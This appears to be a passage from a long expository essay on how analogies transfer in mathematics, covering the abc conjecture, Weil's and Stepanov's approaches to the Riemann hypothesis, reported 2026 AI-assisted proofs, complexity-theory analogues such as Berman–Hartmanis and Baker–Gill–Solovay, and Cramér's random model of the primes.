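- Adding the three and writing D for deg f + deg g + deg h gives nD ≤ 3D − 3.
- Hence n < 3.

Fermat's last theorem took more than 350 years to prove for whole numbers. The proof above fails at its first step because whole numbers have no useful derivative. Suppose D assigns a whole number to each whole number and obeys the two rules that the proof needs, D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b) and D(ab) = aD(b) + bD(a). Putting a = b = 1 in the product rule gives D(1) = 2D(1), so D(1) = 0. Every whole number is a sum of ones, up to sign, so D is zero everywhere. We can keep only the product rule and set D(p) = 1 for each prime p, but then D(2) + D(3) = 2 while D(5) = 1, so differentiating a true equation a + b = c can give a false one.

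A version of this difficulty already appears over finite fields. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, xᵖ + 1 = (x + 1)ᵖ, and the terms of this equation have degree up to p but only two different roots between them. The theorem fails here because the derivative of xᵖ is p · xᵖ⁻¹, which is zero modulo p, so a version for finite fields has to exclude such cases.

The statement can be transferred to whole numbers even though the proof cannot. The logarithm of a number corresponds to the degree, and the radical, the product of the different primes that divide a number, corresponds to the number of roots. Translated literally, the statement says that c is at most rad(abc) whenever a + b = c and the three share no prime factor. This is false for 1 + 80 = 81, where the only primes involved are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30. Allowing a constant factor does not help. If a = 1 and c runs through 9, 81,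 6561 and so on, each the square of the one before, then b = c − 1 is divisible by ever higher powers of 2, so the ratio of c to rad(abc) grows without limit.

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed a weaker statement in 1985. The quality of a triple is log c divided by log rad(abc), which is about 1.29 for 1 + 80 = 81. The abc conjecture, as stated in *Weak Hall's conjecture, approximation gains, and continued fractions* (2026), is that for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples without common factors have quality above 1 + ε. The change was small and could have been found in an afternoon with a list of examples, but proving the conjecture is much harder.

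Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in one step that no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the proof in 2021, but mathematicians generally have not accepted it, according to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. Other work made partial progress. *Radical defects, Wieferich primes, and the abc conjecture* (2026) cites Jared Duker Lichtman's 2025 paper *The abc conjecture is true almost always*. In September 2026, Pasten's *Improved bounds for Szpiro's conjecture* improved a 2013 bound for a closely related conjecture about elliptic curves. That conjecture bounds the logarithm of a certain number attached to the curve by about 6 log N, where N is the curve's conductor. The 2013 bound was a multiple of N log N,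 which is exponentially larger in log N.

On December 7, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture, working "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model Claude, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). The announced theorem includes an explicit formula for the constant that depends on ε, and a version for number fields, according to 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*. Although the Mason–Stothers theorem can be proved in one paragraph, the announced proof of its whole-number counterpart came about four decades later.

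Mathematicians still try things out on the polynomial version of the theorem. *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026) proves its main formula first for polynomials with complex coefficients and then modifies the proof for general function fields. Axiom Math's AI system, AxiomProver, sharpened some of the inequalities in an earlier draft.

### Returns along the way

A mathematician who cared only about the Riemann hypothesis would have gained nothing from Weil's comparison until 2026, although it had led to many other results much earlier.

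In 1949 Weil conjectured that a version of his theorem holds for systems of equations in any number of variables. Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest part in 1974. *Deligne's proof in Weil I (Completing the proof)* (Zhou, 2025) outlines the method, which slices a complicated shape into a family of simpler ones over a line and then bounds how the Frobenius map acts on that family. One consequence concerns the whole numbers τ(n), where τ(n) is the coefficient of xⁿ when the product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ … is multiplied out. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that τ(p) lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2) for every prime p, and this follows from Deligne's theorem.

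Kenkichi Iwasawa got a different result from the analogy by looking for a substitute for the constants. Over a finite field, one can enlarge the field of constants and study how the Frobenius map acts on the result. A number field has no constants to enlarge, but every nonzero element of a finite field is a root of unity, meaning that some power of it is 1. So Iwasawa enlarged number fields in stages by adding roots of unity of order p, p², p³ and so on. The class number of a number field measures how badly unique factorization fails there. In 1959 Iwasawa proved that at the nth stage of such a tower, the exponent of p in the class number is μpⁿ + λn + ν for all large n, where μ, λ and ν are fixed whole numbers. The theory's main conjecture matches a polynomial from this tower with a p-adic version of the zeta function, much as 1 + 3T + 5T² matches the zeta function of the curve above. Barry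 Mazur and Andrew Wiles proved it over the rational numbers in 1984. But the p-adic function differs from Riemann's, and the main conjecture gives no information about the zeros of ζ.

The history of Mordell's conjecture shows how much depends on which proof one tries to transfer. In 1922 Louis Mordell conjectured that a curve of genus at least 2 has only finitely many points with rational coordinates. Yuri Manin proved the version for function fields with complex constants in 1963, but his method relies on differentiation, so there was no obvious way to extend it to number fields. In 1968 Aleksei Parshin found another proof that begins with a reduction that doesn't use differentiation. He attached to each point on the curve a new curve whose bad behavior is confined to a fixed finite set of places, so that finiteness for such curves implies finiteness for points. Gerd Faltings proved the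 required finiteness over number fields in 1983, which established Mordell's conjecture. His proof used Weil's square-root bound, which was also a result of the comparison.

But Faltings's proof gave no method for finding all the points. As 鹭羽 explains, it showed that the list is finite but did not bound the size of the entries. The December 2026 announcement includes such a bound.

### Stepanov's shorter proof

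In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved Weil's bound for many curves without using a surface. Consider y² = f(x) over a field with q elements, where q and the degree m of f are odd, and count the values of x for which f(x) is a nonzero square. Stepanov constructs a nonzero polynomial that has each of these values as a root at least ℓ times, while keeping its degree below roughly ℓq/2 + 2mℓ² + mq. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, even when one counts repetitions. Dividing by ℓ, the number of such x is therefore at most about

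q/2 + 2mℓ + mq/ℓ.

If ℓ = 1, the last term alone is at least q, and the bound is useless because there are only q values of x. When ℓ is close to √q, both error terms are constant multiples of √q. The same argument applied to nonsquares also gives a lower bound, and using the argument over all larger finite fields proves that the zeros lie on the line.

Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, which one checks by differentiating. A root repeats at least ℓ times when the polynomial and its first ℓ − 1 derivatives are zero there. Ordinary derivatives lose information modulo p, so mathematicians use a variant called Hasse derivatives. *Stepanov's method and uniform sumset estimates in arbitrary finite fields* (2026) shows that if the first J Hasse derivatives of a function are identically zero, the function must be a perfect power whose exponent is a power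 of p greater than J.

Stepanov's proof uses less theory than Weil's, but at first sight it is no easier to transfer to whole numbers, because it requires a derivative and whole numbers have none. For 57 years no one found a replacement for the derivative that led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The proofs of 2026

The first major advance came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. They included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width next to the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, who thinks the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from this. Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", though mathematicians had long expected it would need new concepts.

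Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. By his account, it descends from Stepanov's argument. He had been working with Claude on a simpler problem, where new ideas from Fourier analysis made Stepanov's method work without multiplicity, and he looked for a setting where the same ideas could apply to whole numbers. The familiar obstacle was that multiplicity over the integers would mean differentiating a number. They used a chain of theta lifts instead.

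A theta function is a sum such as 1 + 2x + 2x⁴ + 2x⁹ + …, whose exponents are squares. It has unexpected symmetries, and mathematicians call functions with symmetries of this general kind automorphic forms. Theta functions can also depend on two sets of variables. Multiplying an automorphic form in the first set by such a function, then integrating over that set, gives an automorphic form in the second. This operation, called a theta lift, can be repeated. In Alpöge's account, each lift is analogous to one more repetition of a root. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to control a sum over prime powers up to X, which corresponds to Stepanov's multiplicity of about √q.

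Alpöge's story is a recollection by someone with an interest in how people see the discovery, but the written mathematics bears it out. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an account in which the chain does the same work as multiplicity. Liu takes a family of n automorphic forms in a space of dimension D and forms a determinant from their inner products. The chain of lifts gives an upper bound on the logarithm of the determinant. Arithmetic gives a lower bound, ultimately because a nonzero whole number cannot be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This fact plays the part of Stepanov's rule that a nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree. Together the bounds give

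D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mℛ + L) + 2D·I₀.

Here m is the number of lifts, ℛ is a scaled error in a weighted count of prime powers, A is a common normalizing term, and L and I₀ are small errors. Liu shows that n is almost as large as D. If we set them equal, A cancels and the inequality becomes

ℛ ≤ (4L + 2I₀)/m.

Where Stepanov divides by the multiplicity ℓ, Liu divides by the length m of the chain. Liu takes m to be the smallest power of 2 that is at least √x, which makes the error in the count small enough to rule out a zero to the right of the line. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. The same argument covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

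It is harder to say how much credit the analogy deserves. Alpöge used it to decide which argument to imitate and which ingredient to look for. Claude supplied the chain length and most of the technical work, in an area of automorphic forms that Alpöge says he had not mastered. Other people may have noticed the same opportunity but lacked the manpower to pursue it.

### Checking and explaining the proof

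Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof, written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against a small set of logical rules. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all the files compiled and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on separate machines and found no errors. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

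A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, so people still have to make sure that the statement is the right one. Here, the formal statement was older than the proof, which provided a safeguard. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement was added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

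Human explanation has been only slightly slower. On November 25 Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks. The November 22 version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide for readers derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen unproved assumptions. Liu's account, which runs to about 700 pages, follows Sernau's arrangement and proves everything from published mathematics without relying on the Lean files. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped to draft and check it. On December 1 Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of people in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Mathematicians can now follow a complete written argument, but few have had time to absorb one that long, and a short conceptual explanation may still be some way off.

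### The programs that tried to rebuild Weil's geometry

Many of the best-known attacks on the Riemann hypothesis came from a different part of the same comparison. One is the search for a "field with one element", an idea that goes back to Jacques Tits in the 1950s. Weil could build a surface from two copies of a curve because both lie over the same field of constants. Over those constants, the polynomials in x and the polynomials in y combine into polynomials in both variables. Combining two copies of the whole numbers in this way gives only the whole numbers again. A field with one element would serve as the constants for the whole numbers, so that two copies could form something like a surface.

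Christopher Deninger has looked since the 1990s for a space with a flow that would replace the Frobenius map. Each prime p would correspond to a closed orbit of length log p. Alain Connes showed in 1999 that the Riemann hypothesis for a large class of L-functions is equivalent to a trace formula on a space from noncommutative geometry, which studies spaces whose coordinates need not commute.

The outline and contents of Liu's proof show no surface made from two copies of the whole numbers, no flow, and no use of Connes's space. Alpöge does mention one formula that Connes's approach also relies on. It is due to Weil and Andrew Guinand and relates sums over primes to sums over zeros, but it is much older than either program.

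The three programs had correctly identified what was missing from Weil's proof. Stepanov's proof required a different ingredient, and existing mathematics turned out to contain a substitute for it. The tetrahedron's medians are a similar case, where the proof from Ceva's theorem gave little reason for hope and the proof by averaging carried over almost unchanged. But it is easy to see that averaging works in three dimensions, whereas nobody looking at Stepanov's proof in 1969 could have seen that theta lifts would replace multiplicity. Choosing Connes's or Deninger's program over Stepanov's method in 1999 was therefore not an obvious mistake.

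Earlier results from the comparison did contribute to the outcome. Liu's proof uses Selmer groups and Fitting ideals, which are standard tools of Iwasawa theory. On November 29, Liu and Axiom Math separately released extensions to the zeta functions of many number fields. Axiom Math's version uses the averaged Colmez formula, which concerns a measure of complexity that Faltings introduced in proving Mordell's conjecture.

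The search for the missing geometry may also still produce results. 鹭羽 reports that Alpöge and his colleague say their December results came from looking for a missing definition. Their list includes a candidate definition of "absolute" shtukas, which Alpöge believes Scholze and his collaborators had also reached, according to the same report. Vladimir Drinfeld introduced shtukas for function fields in the 1970s, and their definition uses the Frobenius map and two copies of a curve over the same constants.

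## From what can be computed to what can be computed quickly

Computer science offers a closer precedent for agent foundations than Weil's comparison, which did not involve limits on computing. Computability theory studies what a machine can compute with unlimited time. In the 1970s, researchers copied many of its definitions into complexity theory, which studies what a machine can compute quickly. Researchers in agent foundations do much the same when they start with a reasoner that has unlimited computing power and ask which results still hold when that power is limited, as in bounded versions of Löb's theorem.

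A set of strings is decidable if some program always halts and correctly answers whether a given string belongs to it. A set is listable if some program prints all its members and nothing else, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. For example, the set of programs that eventually halt is listable, because one can run all programs in parallel and print each one that stops. Equivalently, a set is listable if its members, and only its members, have certificates that a program can check. For a halting program, the number of steps it takes is a certificate.

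When programs must run in polynomial time, the counterpart of the decidable sets is P, the class of sets for which some program can decide membership in polynomial time. The counterpart of the listable sets is NP, the class of sets whose members have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT is the set of logical formulas that are true for at least one assignment of true or false to their variables. It is in NP because such an assignment serves as a certificate. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that for every set in NP, a polynomial-time program can translate each string into a formula that is in SAT exactly when the string is in the set.

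| Theorem with unlimited time | Copy with a time limit | The copy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some listable set is not decidable (Turing, 1936) | P ≠ NP | open, widely believed |
| If a set and its complement are both listable, the set is decidable | If a set and its complement are both in NP, the set is in P | open, widely disbelieved |
| All complete listable sets are one set in different notations (Myhill, 1955) | The same for NP-complete sets (Berman and Hartmanis, 1977) | open, with serious doubts |

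### Running two searches at once

The theorem in the middle row has a very short proof. We can decide whether x belongs to a set by running the program that lists the set and the program that lists its complement, alternating one step of each. Since x is on exactly one of the lists, one of the programs eventually prints it, and x belongs to the set if that program is the first one.

Computer scientists write NP ∩ coNP for the class of sets whose members and nonmembers both have short certificates that can be checked quickly. We can still search for both kinds at once, and the search will end, but there are 2ⁿ possible certificates of n bits. If n is 100 and a computer checks a billion per second, trying them all takes about 40 trillion years. The original proof only needs the search to end, but the analogous proof needs it to end quickly, and a certificate that is easy to check may be very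 hard to find.

Most experts think the copied statement is false, and their usual example is factoring. A number's full factorization is a short proof of whether it has a prime factor below a given limit. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97, so it has a prime factor below 90 but none below 50. The question is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, but nobody has published a way to answer it in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. If someone did, they would break RSA encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumors in November that an AI model had done so were false.

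Over the years, other problems in NP ∩ coNP have been shown to be in P, including linear programming in 1979 and testing whether a number is prime in 2002. In a mean-payoff game, two players push a token along arrows that carry numbers, one trying to raise the long-run average and the other to lower it. In October, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) called these games one of the rare combinatorial problems in NP ∩ coNP and a polynomial-time algorithm for them "a major open question". A month later, Lu, Xiao and Fang's *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gave one, building on a method of OpenAI's. The algorithm also covers games with any fixed number of random positions. Parity games, which engineers use to check programs against specifications, reduce to mean-payoff games, so they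 are now known to be in P as well.

The belief that NP ∩ coNP is larger than P therefore relies mostly on problems from cryptography, and on many people having looked for fast algorithms and failed. Such failures became somewhat weaker evidence in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had assumed for decades. Under that hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm runs in time below 2^(cn) for every c > 0, though still far above any polynomial.

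### The Berman–Hartmanis conjecture

John Myhill proved that any two complete listable sets A and B are isomorphic, meaning that a computable rule pairs every string with exactly one string, matching members of A with members of B and non-members with non-members. Suppose f translates questions about A into questions about B, g does the reverse, and neither gives two strings the same translation. Myhill pairs strings one at a time. To find a partner for x, he tries f(x). If f(x) already has a partner x′, he tries f(x′), and so on until he reaches an unused string. He finds partners for strings on B's side in the same way, using g.

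This is too slow under a time limit, because the partner of a string of length n can depend on all the shorter strings, and there are about 2ⁿ of them. Leonard Berman and Juris Hartmanis gave a different proof, which requires f and g to make strings longer and to be easy to undo. They trace backward from x, checking whether x equals g(y) for some y, then whether that y equals f(x′) for some x′, and so on. Each step back gives a shorter string, so the trail ends after at most about n steps. If it ends on A's side, they pair x with f(x), and if it ends on B's side, they pair x with the string that g translates into x. Computing the pairing takes polynomial time in both directions.

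Berman and Hartmanis obtained such translations by padding, which means attaching an arbitrary message to a string without changing whether it belongs to the set. In SAT, one adds a new variable for each bit of the message and requires the variable to be true if the bit is 1 and false if it is 0. Attaching a string to its own translation makes the translation longer and easy to undo. *Polynomial-Time Axioms of Choice and Polynomial-Time Cardinality* (2023) recounts their proof that an NP-complete set is isomorphic to SAT exactly when it allows padding. Essentially all the NP-complete sets known at the time allowed it, according to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), and Berman and Hartmanis conjectured that all NP-complete sets are isomorphic.

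This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample was biased. Nobody had looked for an NP-complete set without padding. The known examples were problems about formulas, graphs and schedules that people found interesting for other reasons, and it is usually easy to add an irrelevant piece to a formula or a graph.

In 1985, Deborah Joseph and Paul Young questioned whether all NP-complete sets are isomorphic. In computability theory, anyone can undo a one-to-one translation by trying every string until one gives the right result. With a time limit, that search may take too long. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to undo, and a simplified version of their idea uses a one-to-one one-way function f to scramble SAT. The set of all f(φ) with φ in SAT is still NP-complete, because f itself translates SAT into it and φ together with its satisfying assignment is a certificate. But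 an isomorphism with SAT would require a way to pad the scrambled formulas, and the obvious way is to unscramble them first, though nobody has proved that this is the only way.

In 1989, Stuart Kurtz, Stephen Mahaney and James Royer added a different kind of evidence by giving all programs access to an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that checks in one step whether a string belongs to some fixed set. If coin flips determine that set, then with probability 1 the conjecture is false for programs that can use the oracle, because the random set provides extremely good one-way functions. A few years later, Stephen Fenner, Fortnow and Kurtz built a different oracle for which the conjecture is true.

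Not all one-way functions count against the conjecture. In 2009 Manindra Agrawal and Osamu Watanabe showed that if a certain type exists, then all NP-complete sets translate into one another by one-to-one, lengthening functions, which a program can compute given some advice for each input length. This is part of what Berman and Hartmanis needed.

A proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, even a set with a single member is NP-complete, and no pairing can match its one member with the infinitely many formulas in SAT. Since P versus NP was still open in December 2026, nobody has proved the conjecture. Someone could in principle refute it without settling P versus NP, but Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theoretical results that OpenAI released in October, does not list a refutation.

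### Mahaney's theorem

The conjecture implies that no sparse set is NP-complete, a claim that people could study separately. A set is sparse if the number of its members of length at most n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. SAT has exponentially many members of length at most n, and a fast isomorphism cannot map them all into a sparse set because it lengthens strings at most polynomially. *NP-hard sets are not sparse unless P=NP* (2016) describes how Berman and Hartmanis asked whether a sparse NP-complete set existed, since such a set would have refuted their conjecture.

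Mahaney proved in 1982 that no sparse set is NP-complete unless P = NP. The following proof uses a later idea of Ogiwara and Watanabe. Suppose a fast function h translates NP problems into a sparse set S. Given a formula φ with n variables, we write each assignment as a string of n bits and order the strings alphabetically. The question "does φ have a satisfying assignment at or before w?" is in NP, so h turns it into a string h(φ, w), which we call the label of w. If a is the first satisfying assignment, the answer is no for every w before a and yes from a onward.

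- Build the assignments one bit at a time. Each partial assignment covers a block of full assignments, and it gets the label of the last one in its block.
- If two blocks have the same label, their answers are the same. Either a comes after both blocks or a is no later than the end of the earlier one, so we can discard the later block and everything between them.
- All the remaining labels differ. The block that contains a and all the blocks after it have labels in S. But S has at most some polynomial number p of strings that short, so a must be in one of the last p blocks, and we can discard the rest.
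- Add another bit to each surviving partial assignment and repeat.

At most p candidates survive each round, and after n rounds we can simply test them. This would solve SAT in polynomial time.

Mahaney's theorem holds whether or not Berman and Hartmanis were right, so it is a clear case of a by-product, a result that keeps its value if the analogy fails. As *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* notes, Ogiwara and Watanabe extended it to translations that query the sparse set a fixed number of times. This implies that a fast program for SAT must make more than polynomially many mistakes unless P = NP. Otherwise its mistakes would form a sparse set, and one could get the right answer by running the program and checking whether the formula is in that set.

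### Baker, Gill and Solovay's barrier

Turing's theorem is the most important one that researchers hoped to copy. Suppose a program H could decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text as input, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. D would halt on its own text exactly when it doesn't, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of argument diagonalization.

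Part of this transfers. Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used diagonalization in 1965 to show that machines with more time can solve more problems, which implies that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P. But separating P from NP this way would require a single machine that is allowed to guess certificates and that gives a different answer from each polynomial-time program on at least one input. The machine's running time has a fixed bound, such as n³, while some of those programs take n⁴ or n¹⁰⁰ steps. It would have to use guessing to find their answers without running them in full, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does this.

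In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no argument of the same general type can work, by finding one oracle for which P = NP and another for which P ≠ NP.

P = NP holds relative to an oracle that solves any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Letting a machine with this oracle also guess certificates adds no power. The certificates can be tried one after another, reusing the same memory each time, so the oracle can already solve any problem the guessing machine could.

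A simplified construction gives an oracle relative to which P ≠ NP. The oracle's set contains exactly one secret string of each length n, and the problem is to decide whether the secret string of length n begins with 1. The secret string is a certificate for either answer, since one call to the oracle confirms it. But a polynomial-time program can query only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ candidates. We go through all such programs in turn. For each, we pick a new and sufficiently large length, answer no to all its queries about strings of that length, and see what it outputs. We then choose a secret string of that length that the program didn't query and that makes its output wrong.

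Turing's argument runs programs and reverses their answers but never examines how they work, so it remains valid unchanged if every program can use the same oracle. Any proof of P ≠ NP that also remains valid with any shared oracle would prove P ≠ NP for the first oracle, where it is false. A proof of P = NP would fail in the same way for the second. No argument of this kind can prove the copied statement about running two searches either, because with the secret-string oracle the problem is in NP ∩ coNP but not in P.

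A barrier result is a theorem showing that a given kind of transfer cannot reach its goal. William Gasarch summarizes such results as "Technique X will not suffice to prove Y" in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He thinks that if AI systems failed to solve a problem for ten years, we probably could not conclude that known techniques will not suffice, because the systems may miss connections or their makers may lose interest. The Baker–Gill–Solovay theorem is much stronger evidence than such a failure would be, and it was available four years after Stephen Cook posed the P versus NP question.

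However, a barrier rules out only a method of proof, and the conclusion may still be true. In an interactive proof, a fast checker asks random questions of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle for which some sets in coNP have no interactive proofs. Two years later, Fortnow and others, followed by Adi Shamir, proved that without an oracle every problem solvable with polynomial memory has one. They rewrote logical formulas as polynomials and evaluated them at numbers other than 0 and 1, which requires access to the formula's structure. The theorem, IP = PSPACE, is false for a random oracle, which is a good reason to give little weight to the random-oracle evidence against Berman and Hartmanis. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that researchers recently found an oracle for which even some problems that quantum computers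 can solve have no interactive proofs. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved another barrier, showing that the polynomial method used for IP = PSPACE cannot settle P versus NP on its own.

Diagonalization still produces new results. Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP, which implies that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix (the determinant without the minus signs) takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP that uses diagonalization in one of its two main cases. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't carry over to ordinary computation, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and some questions change difficulty between the two settings. For example, testing whether a logical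 circuit can output true is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers, while a fast randomized test can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial.

Fortnow still doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson disagrees. Basu and Sabin quote him as feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far" (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). Given how many problems were solved in 2026, Fortnow's confidence that he won't see a proof is hard to justify, though the barriers explain why P versus NP has stayed open.

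### Infinite sets and shallow circuits

In the early 1980s Sipser developed a comparison that worked much better. He treated "countably many", the size of the list 1, 2, 3, …, as the infinite counterpart of "polynomially many". He applied it to circuits made of layers of AND and OR gates, where each gate can have any number of inputs. A circuit's depth is its number of layers.

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones. An infinite sequence can contain infinitely many ones, so Sipser kept only the property that changing any single bit changes the value, and called any function on infinite sequences with this property a parity function. He showed that no circuit with countably many gates and a finite number of layers computes such a function. For any such circuit, there are "typical" sequences whose output is determined by finitely many initial bits,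 so that every typical sequence starting with those bits gives the same output. Changing one later bit of a typical sequence produces another typical sequence with the same output, so the circuit does not compute a parity function.

In 1981, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Sipser proved the finite counterpart, that no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size compute parity. A finite circuit has no endless supply of later bits, so they used counting instead. They set most of the n variables to 0 or 1 at random and left about √n of them free. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, which fixes its output. After a few rounds, the gates near the bottom depend on so few variables that one can rewrite each AND of ORs as an OR of ANDs without adding many gates, merge it with the ORs above, and remove a layer. The circuit must still compute the parity of the m remaining variables,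 or its opposite. Once only two layers are left, say an OR of ANDs, each AND has to read all m variables, because otherwise changing an unread one would change the parity but could leave the output at 1. Such a circuit needs 2^(m−1) ANDs, far too many for one that started with polynomial size.

Set theorists had long known that allowing more alternations of countable unions and intersections always produces new sets. In 1983, Sipser also carried this result over to circuits, showing that circuits of polynomial size and depth k + 1 can compute functions that circuits of polynomial size and depth k cannot.

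The infinite version probably wasn't needed to find the parity theorem, since Miklós Ajtai found the theorem independently while working on questions in logic. But the infinite version correctly indicated what was true, and it suggested a proof strategy whose missing part people could identify and replace. The theorem was also useful, since Furst, Saxe and Sipser had wanted it to build a new oracle, and Andrew Yao built that oracle in 1985 after strengthening their bound.

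It is a classical theorem in set theory that a certain infinite counterpart of NP contains a set whose complement it does not contain. In 1984 Sipser found a new proof that avoids diagonalization, hoping that a finite version would separate NP from coNP, and hence from P, but nobody has found such a version. Ten years later Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved that there is an obstacle to extending the circuit approach. Arguments like the parity proof identify a property that most functions have, that no function computed by small circuits of the relevant kind has, and that a program can check quickly from a function's full table of values. If such a property existed for small circuits of unlimited depth, it could be used to distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom ones that cryptographers build, which would break cryptography that most experts believe is secure.

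## Analogies that made false predictions, and how they were repaired

Sometimes the statement people carry over by analogy is false, not just hard to prove. The literal translation of the Mason–Stothers theorem to integers is false. Number theorists fixed it by allowing a slightly higher limit, but most repairs take more work.

### Primes as random numbers

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a model in which chance decides which numbers are prime. It selects each n from 3 onward independently, with probability 1/ln n, the real density of primes near n. Questions that are very hard for the primes become easy for the random set, and the hope is that the answers agree. (Work on heuristic arguments aims at estimates of a similar kind for neural networks.)

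Many of the model's answers seem to agree with those for the real primes. With probability 1, the number of random primes up to x differs from its expected value by little more than √x. Banks, Ford and Tao note in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) that the same statement about the real primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so this prediction is right if the hypothesis is true. *Small gaps between prime numbers* uses the model to estimate how soon another prime follows a large prime p. The chance that the gap is longer than λ ln p is about e^(−λ), so about 37% of gaps should be longer than the average, ln p.

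But taken literally, the model also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. It selects both n and n + 1 with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summed over all n below a million, this gives about 6,200 pairs, and the total grows without limit. Only one such pair exists, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

The correction compares, for each prime p, how often p divides neither of two numbers. For two independent random numbers the chance is (1 − 1/p)². For n and n + 2, where p is odd, n has to avoid two of the p possible remainders, so the chance is 1 − 2/p. The correct factor for p is the ratio of the two, which is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. For p = 2 the factor is 2, because n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. Multiplying all these factors gives

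2 · (3/4) · (15/16) · (35/36) · … ≈ 2 · 0.6602 ≈ 1.32,

where 0.6602 is the twin-prime constant. The corrected estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 2 is therefore 1.32 times the original one, or about 8,250 below a million. The true number is 8,169. For neighbors n and n + 1, the factor for p = 2 is zero, so the false prediction disappears.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured this formula in 1923, thirteen years before Cramér's paper, so specialists already knew what the model left out. The uncorrected model is wrong about almost every particular pattern, but it still works for typical gaps because the correction factors for different patterns average to 1.

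The formula implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which was still unproved in September 2026. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, 韩 (2026) interviewed the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su, who had used AI to show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Su expects the bound to fall further, but says that finer calculation will not remove a structural obstacle to sieve methods called the parity problem.

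### Maier's theorem and Granville's revision

Cramér was mainly interested in the longest gaps. The probability that a run of y numbers near x contains no random prime is about e^(−y/ln x). There are about x places where such a run could start, so we should expect to find one if x · e^(−y/ln x) is at least 1, which is true for y up to (ln x)². Cramér suggested that the longest gaps between real primes might grow the same way. Apart from gaps after very small primes, the known gap below 10^18 that comes closest to (ln x)² is the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371, which is 92% of (ln x)².

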